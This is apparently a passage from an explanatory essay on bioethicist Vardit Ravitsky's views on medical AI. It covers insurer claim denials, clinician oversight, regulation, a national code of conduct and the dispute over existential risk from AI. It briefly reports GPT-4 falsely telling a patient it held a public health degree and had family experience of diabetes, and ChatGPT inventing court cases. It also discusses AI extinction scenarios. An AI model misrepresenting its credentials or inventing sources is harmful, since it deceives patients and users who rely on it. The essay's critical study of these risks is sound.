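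It cites a California law that lets insurers use AI alone to approve claims but not to deny them. This distinction is sensible because a wrongful denial can harm a patient's health, whereas a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. A national survey found that most health insurers already use AI on requests for approval and up to 12% use it for automated denials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Will AI destroy or enhance healthcare?*. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), the physician Isaac Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in approval rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

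### Keeping a human in charge

Ravitsky expects clinicians to be "seduced" into giving AI harder tasks and more independence. "We should resist the temptation to let AI be autonomous," she said in an interview reported in The Hastings Center's *Ravitsky Discusses AI in Health Care on Radio Show*.

A Swedish trial supports her enthusiasm for AI but doesn't test this warning. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on about 106,000 women who had mammograms. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference was not statistically significant.

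Because people supervised the AI, the trial can't show how it would perform alone. But the results somewhat challenge Ravitsky's position. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, so screening improved while people did less of it. Anyone who wants to keep the remaining human readers should be able to explain what they add.

Utah is testing autonomy more directly with a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which an AI agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Mello writes that physicians will check its decisions only at first. Medical and pharmacy associations objected that AI should not be making care decisions. By Ravitsky's own standard, the AI should be compared with current care, in which some patients presumably run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor. Her warning seems too broad here, since renewing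 a familiar prescription is usually less risky than diagnosing melanoma.

Where human oversight is needed, it has to involve more than signing off on the AI's recommendation. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, argues that a doctor who sees an AI recommendation no longer judges independently, because the recommendation has already shaped how she sees the case. She also has a reason to agree with the software even when she doubts it. If the patient does badly after she follows it, she shares the blame with the hospital and the vendor, whereas if she had rejected it, she would look reckless.

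Two proposals from Israel are meant to prevent this. Or Hadar (2026), in ynet's *First Interpret Alone, Then Turn to AI*, reports that doctors were instructed to make their own interpretation before consulting AI and warned that they could become rubber stamps. Tal Shahaf (2026), in ynet's *Humans Err More*, reports that Shahar Shelly, who developed an AI system at Rambam hospital, suggests requiring the doctor to complete one step of each decision. Both might help doctors keep their skills. But a full independent reading takes as long as it did before AI, so a hospital that requires one will save much less time than it hoped.

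### Rules and shared evidence

Knutsson's *AI disclosure in healthcare* (2026) explains that no single US federal law requires broad disclosure of AI in health care. The Hastings Center's *Welcome to Hastings on the Hill* describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, so what patients are told about AI may depend on the state they live in.

The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August on regulating generative AI in medical devices. It sorts risks by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). This seems a better guide than a general warning against autonomy, because it could let a device do simple tasks alone and still require a doctor for dangerous ones. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.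 AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb proposes that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers build and use themselves.

Rules would work better if regulators knew what was happening in hospitals. Ravitsky told Lee she was surprised that each institution chooses its own tools. She sees nobody collecting information on what each one buys, what principles guide the choice, and what the results are. In a paper quoted in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues similarly complain that developers and users of AI know little about one another's practices.

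This may be her most useful practical point, because doctors can't supervise a tool well without knowing where it tends to fail. A clinic that sees ten melanomas a year can't tell from its own patients whether a skin device misses too many of them, but a hundred clinics pooling their results probably could.

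## Bioethicists in AI policy and the dispute over existential risk

Hospitals probably won't pool their results unless someone presses them to, and Ravitsky wants bioethicists to help health systems with practical problems like this one. She told Lee that bioethicists have been "naysayers" about earlier technologies and "will become irrelevant" if they continue, because AI is arriving fast regardless of what they think of it. She wants them to ask how medicine should adopt AI rather than whether it should.

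She also argues that the stakes are high, because a diagnostic error can kill, a breach of privacy can make patients refuse useful tools, and clinicians may come to feel replaceable. These risks are a good reason to want ethical advice. Her point about irrelevance is a prediction about whose advice people will listen to, and she gives no example of bioethicists losing influence by objecting to a technology.

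### Asking how and still saying no

An ethicist who asks only how to adopt a technology concedes that it should be adopted. The ethicist also loses leverage, since a company has little reason to change a product for an adviser who will approve it anyway.

Cathy Lively of Columbia University gives a darker version of this worry in an abstract published by The Center for the Study of Bioethics. She draws on the Lancet Commission on Medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust, which documented how German doctors and scientists came to accept a reversal of their ethics through small changes that each became normal. She concludes that bioethicists must adapt to acceptable advances, resist policies that violate core principles, and consider when professional disobedience is justified. The comparison is extreme for note-taking software, but a hospital could also take a series of reasonable steps and end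 up with an arrangement that nobody would have approved at the outset.

Ravitsky's own statements partly answer the objection. She has said that medicine should resist letting AI be autonomous, and the abstract she co-wrote for the same conference proposes to protect "shared moral governance" from AI. Both address the question of whether to use AI. On the most charitable reading, she considers that question settled for AI in medicine as a whole but open for each particular use. That position is sensible, though more cautious than her slogan. She doesn't seem to have named any product now on sale that hospitals should refuse.

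### A code of conduct for medical AI

Ravitsky served on the steering committee for the National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025). The code's ten principles and six commitments are meant to be short enough to remember while making a decision. The table gives the commitments as Ravitsky listed them to PRIM&R, with explanations based mainly on what Laura Adams, who led the project, told Lee.

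| Commitment | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Advance humanity | Putting human health and connection first |
| Ensure equity | Distributing risks and benefits fairly |
| Engage impacted individuals | Giving patients and clinicians a say at every stage, from the first idea onward |
| Improve workforce well-being | Easing the load on clinicians and renewing their sense of purpose |
| Monitor performance | Checking that tools keep working once clinicians use them |
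| Innovate and learn | Using the results to improve care |

Adams's team compared at least 60 existing sets of guidelines. Few made human health the priority, and few covered monitoring AI after adoption or its effect on the environment. Adams admitted that she had at first wanted to leave out the environment because it seemed too remote from health, but a colleague from Stanford changed her mind. She wanted a shared code because she feared that AI guidelines would become as fragmented as US privacy laws, which had made her earlier attempt to exchange health records across the country extremely costly.

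The code gives separate guidance to seven groups: AI developers, researchers, organisations that deliver or pay for care, patients and those around them, federal agencies, safety specialists, and ethics specialists. Ravitsky considers this its main strength, because each group gets examples of how the commitments apply to its own work. For a developer, engaging people might mean asking patients what a tool should do before building it. Adams insists that those patients must be able to change the decision, not just tell their story.

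The code is voluntary. *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (Korsen, 2025) describes the framework as a "touchstone" for organisations writing their own rules, and the National Academy of Medicine says it intended "field alignment rather than a one-size-fits-all set of rules". The code's executive summary lists independent evaluation, certification and public reporting among the next steps. Until those exist, a hospital can endorse the code without following it, and its patients will have no easy way to tell. The code is probably most useful to a small hospital that has no ethicist and wants a list of questions to ask a vendor.

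### Hastings on the Hill

Ravitsky also tries to reach legislators through Hastings on the Hill, which turns bioethics research into material that policymakers can use, starting with medical AI. She told PRIM&R that members of Congress and their staff are busy and that everyone is competing for their attention, so the project tells the story of Mrs. Jones in the hope that readers will ask what they would want for themselves or their mothers.

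Each stage of the story comes with a summary of the ethical issues and multiple-choice questions. According to The Hastings Center's *Hastings Center Releases Medical AI Ethics Tool for Policymakers, Patients, and Providers*, the center invited policy experts from across the political spectrum to review the tool for accuracy and usefulness. The center also offers policymakers and industry leaders direct advice from its scholars. The Greenwall Foundation supports the project, with further money from the Donaghue Foundation and Bridge2AI.

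There seems to be no public evidence that either project has changed a law or regulation. The center's announcement names no bill or rule that drew on its material. Adams publicized the code in about 50 talks in one year, and Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025) reported on a webinar in which several of the co-authors presented it. Both projects are recent, and their influence is hard to trace because legislative aides rarely say when they borrow an idea from a briefing. But Ravitsky recommends cooperation partly because it keeps bioethicists influential, so her case needs some examples of that influence.

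### "AI and the falling sky"

In *AI and the falling sky*, submitted in November 2023, Jecker, Ravitsky and three colleagues say they think existential risk from AI is getting too much of policymakers' limited attention, at the expense of more pressing dangers. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, had called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

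An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The paper's title comes from an old story, which its authors tell in a Buddhist version. A fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and the other animals join it in a stampede. A lion stops them before they all run into the sea.

The authors first argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, including biased algorithms, false information, the displacement of human artists and threats to privacy. In one of their examples, a US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. In another, GPT-4 told a patient that it had a master's degree in public health and family experience with diabetes.

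They then question the people warning about AI. Technology executives make money from AI, which gives them a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about its ethics. Other warnings come from longtermists, who consider improving the distant future a key moral priority. The authors say that anyone worried about AI should also consider other threats to humanity and the good that AI could do.

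Jecker, Atuire and colleagues still conclude that people should take existential risk from AI seriously. They suggest ways to reduce it, using a formula from safety engineering in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. Building a culture of safety in companies reduces the hazard, designing safety into systems early reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. Their blog post about the paper, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), is less balanced. In it they write of "AI doomsayers" and say that ethicists should start with the power of the technology giants.

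### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, but they generally stayed just as worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. In one experiment the catastrophe headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious, but the effect was borderline and didn't recur in a larger experiment.

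These results count against the claim as a description of public opinion, though reading five headlines once is different from years of news coverage. The experiments didn't measure where money and legislators' time go, which may matter more, so they can't test the blog post's claim that alarm steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats.

Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng doubt the claim about resources too. PhilArchive lists their reply among the published commentaries on the paper. They say that existential risk gets plenty of attention but no corresponding share of resources, and they suggest using that attention to interest people in AI ethics generally. Their suggestion fits the experiments better than the idea that worrying about one problem makes people worry less about another.

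### Are other catastrophes as likely?

Jecker and colleagues call it "a plausible assumption" that other threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. They name nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, but give no estimates.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, review research on the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. By one estimate, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, but it probably wouldn't cause extinction directly. Two leading longtermists, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, think the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, though other scientists say the worst cases are dangerously underexplored. Extinction from a natural pandemic is also very unlikely. Engineered germs come closest to AI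 as an extinction risk. Some researchers call the chance that they would wipe out humanity extremely low, while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 this century.

For AI, the review cites a survey of 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Nobody can check such guesses against past cases, and people who work on AI may overrate its power. Many research leaders think these outcomes highly unlikely. Even so, the assumption looks wrong for most of the threats on the paper's list. Engineered germs are the most likely exception. The authors sometimes treat a terrible event as an existential one. For example, they include extreme weather that could "annihilate entire communities", which falls far short of their own definition.

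Their argument that risks interact is stronger. Survivors of a nuclear war would be less able to cope with later disasters, so policies that reduce several dangers at once are especially valuable. They also complain that other existential risks are "conspicuously absent" from most discussions of AI risk, but the one-sentence statement they quote from the AI companies' leaders mentions pandemics and nuclear war.

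### Weighing benefits against extinction

The paper's other assumption is that enormous benefits from AI are at least as likely as existential harm. This one is easier to accept because some benefits have begun to arrive. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, which could speed up the search for drugs. Researchers using AI also found the antibiotics halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023.

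In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose AI had a 60% chance of curing most cancers and a 3% chance of killing everyone. The cure would be twenty times as likely, but it would still be reasonable to deal with the 3% risk first, because people could find the cure later but could not undo extinction.

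Ravitsky would point out that delay also does harm, because patients die while they wait for better treatment. But a pause limited to the most powerful general systems need not stop the work the authors praise, since researchers made those discoveries with specialised tools. The authors anticipate this reply and argue that it may be impossible to tell in practice which research is dangerous. If they are right, that is as much a reason for caution as for continuing the research.

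### What we owe to future people

Longtermists start from the premise that, if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Ord argues that risking future people's existence for a present advantage "privileges a tiny minority of humans". MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and say what they would want people to do today.

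Jecker and colleagues reply that this reasoning could justify sacrificing living people for a distant goal. The danger is clearest in *strong* longtermism, which says that future needs should arguably take precedence over present ones. MacAskill's milder definition makes the future *a* key priority, which leaves room for others, but Jecker and colleagues note that he accepts moving some resources away from present problems such as global poverty.

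They also object that longtermism's leading proponents are mostly white, male and Western, and that its utilitarian reasoning neglects traditions built on community. This is a good reason to consult more people, but it doesn't show that longtermism is false. One tradition they recommend may support part of it. They cite work on African philosophy that treats past, present and future generations as one community, which is a strong reason to care about descendants, though they add that this philosophy may also permit some partiality towards the living.

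They also argue that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity are not wronged by never existing. Philosophers disagree about this, but either way the argument leaves out the people the AI would kill. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that a growing number of research leaders think AI with general, human-level abilities could arrive within decades or even years. If those leaders are right, many of the potential victims are already alive, and people don't have to be longtermists to worry about them. The paper would be more convincing if it separated the case for longtermism from the case for preventing an AI catastrophe.

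Several commentators agreed with Ravitsky and her co-authors. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, says that longtermists let uncertain benefits for an infinite group outweigh concrete harms to people now, and that this often serves their own status, power and profit. Leonard Fleck agrees that existential risk is a distraction and points to the questions of justice that AI already raises in health care. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, look for a middle way, a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider present needs and future risks together. Ravitsky and her co-authors thanked the commentators for raising concerns they hadn't considered, but the title of their reply, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), suggests that they kept their position.

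### Industry at the table

In 2024 Ravitsky endorsed the warning that relying on AI companies for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest. In 2025 she told PRIM&R that she was impressed by the committee behind the National Academy of Medicine's code, which included Microsoft, Google, Kaiser, Mayo, the insurer UnitedHealth, patient representatives and ethicists. She felt that they all wanted to help patients. The author information published with the code lists Andrew Bindman, Kaiser Permanente's chief medical officer.

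The two positions are compatible, because the paper objects to technology leaders *leading* the debate, and they were only some of the committee's many members. A code for hospitals would also be worse if nobody who builds or buys the tools had helped to write it. Nancy Jecker, the paper's lead author, seems to make a similar distinction. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she says technology workers shouldn't lead public debates on ethics, then praises a research partnership in which Amazon and Nvidia are investing.

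Still, members of a mixed committee can have unequal power. The 2024 paper cites research showing that industry generally has more say than the public in writing AI guidelines. An insurer can save money when software denies claims, as it did with Mrs. Jones's, so it has an interest in how strict the rules are. The committee produced a code that companies can endorse without giving anything up, though that may only be because the academy can't regulate anyone. The best evidence of who had influence would be a record of what members proposed and what the committee dropped.

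The paper also applies its argument unevenly. If profit gives executives a reason to exaggerate AI's dangers, it gives them a more obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits, yet the authors want people to hear more about the benefits. In his commentary, Paolo Corsico observes that journals make authors declare their interests but also often hide authors' names from reviewers. Both practices make sense, because knowing who stands to gain from a claim is a reason to check it more carefully but doesn't replace the checking.

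### The Paris conference

On 11 and 12 June 2026, The Hastings Center and three other institutions held a conference in Paris called "Existential Threats and Other Disasters". The Center for the Study of Bioethics and its partners included AI among the themes, describing it as both an opportunity and a "potential existential danger". In its programme, the Center for the Study of Bioethics listed Ravitsky as giving opening remarks and a closing keynote.

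It also included people whose ideas she and her co-authors had criticised. Ingmar Persson was to argue that people's power to do harm has outgrown their kindness, so humanity may not survive unless people use technology to improve themselves morally. The 2024 paper had called an earlier version of this proposal "incendiary and potentially offensive", because it assumes that people who put the present first are the ones who need improving. Ord's talk was relevant to the paper's argument about benefits. According to his abstract, whether faster progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, and so little is known about this that it may be better to choose which kinds of progress to advance.

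The talk closest to Ravitsky's 2024 position was by Nicholas Agar, whose session she was due to moderate. He distinguishes "charismatic" threats, such as the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, from dull ones such as climate change. He argues that people have a limited capacity for worry and devote too much of it to charismatic threats.

There is little reason to think that Ravitsky has moved closer to the longtermists, although the guest list might suggest it. The Hastings Center had already helped organise a conference with the same main title in Montenegro in June 2024, where the authors planned to present *AI and the falling sky*. Her Paris abstract is about chatbots in human relationships and doesn't mention extinction, and she doesn't appear to have said that she has changed her mind.
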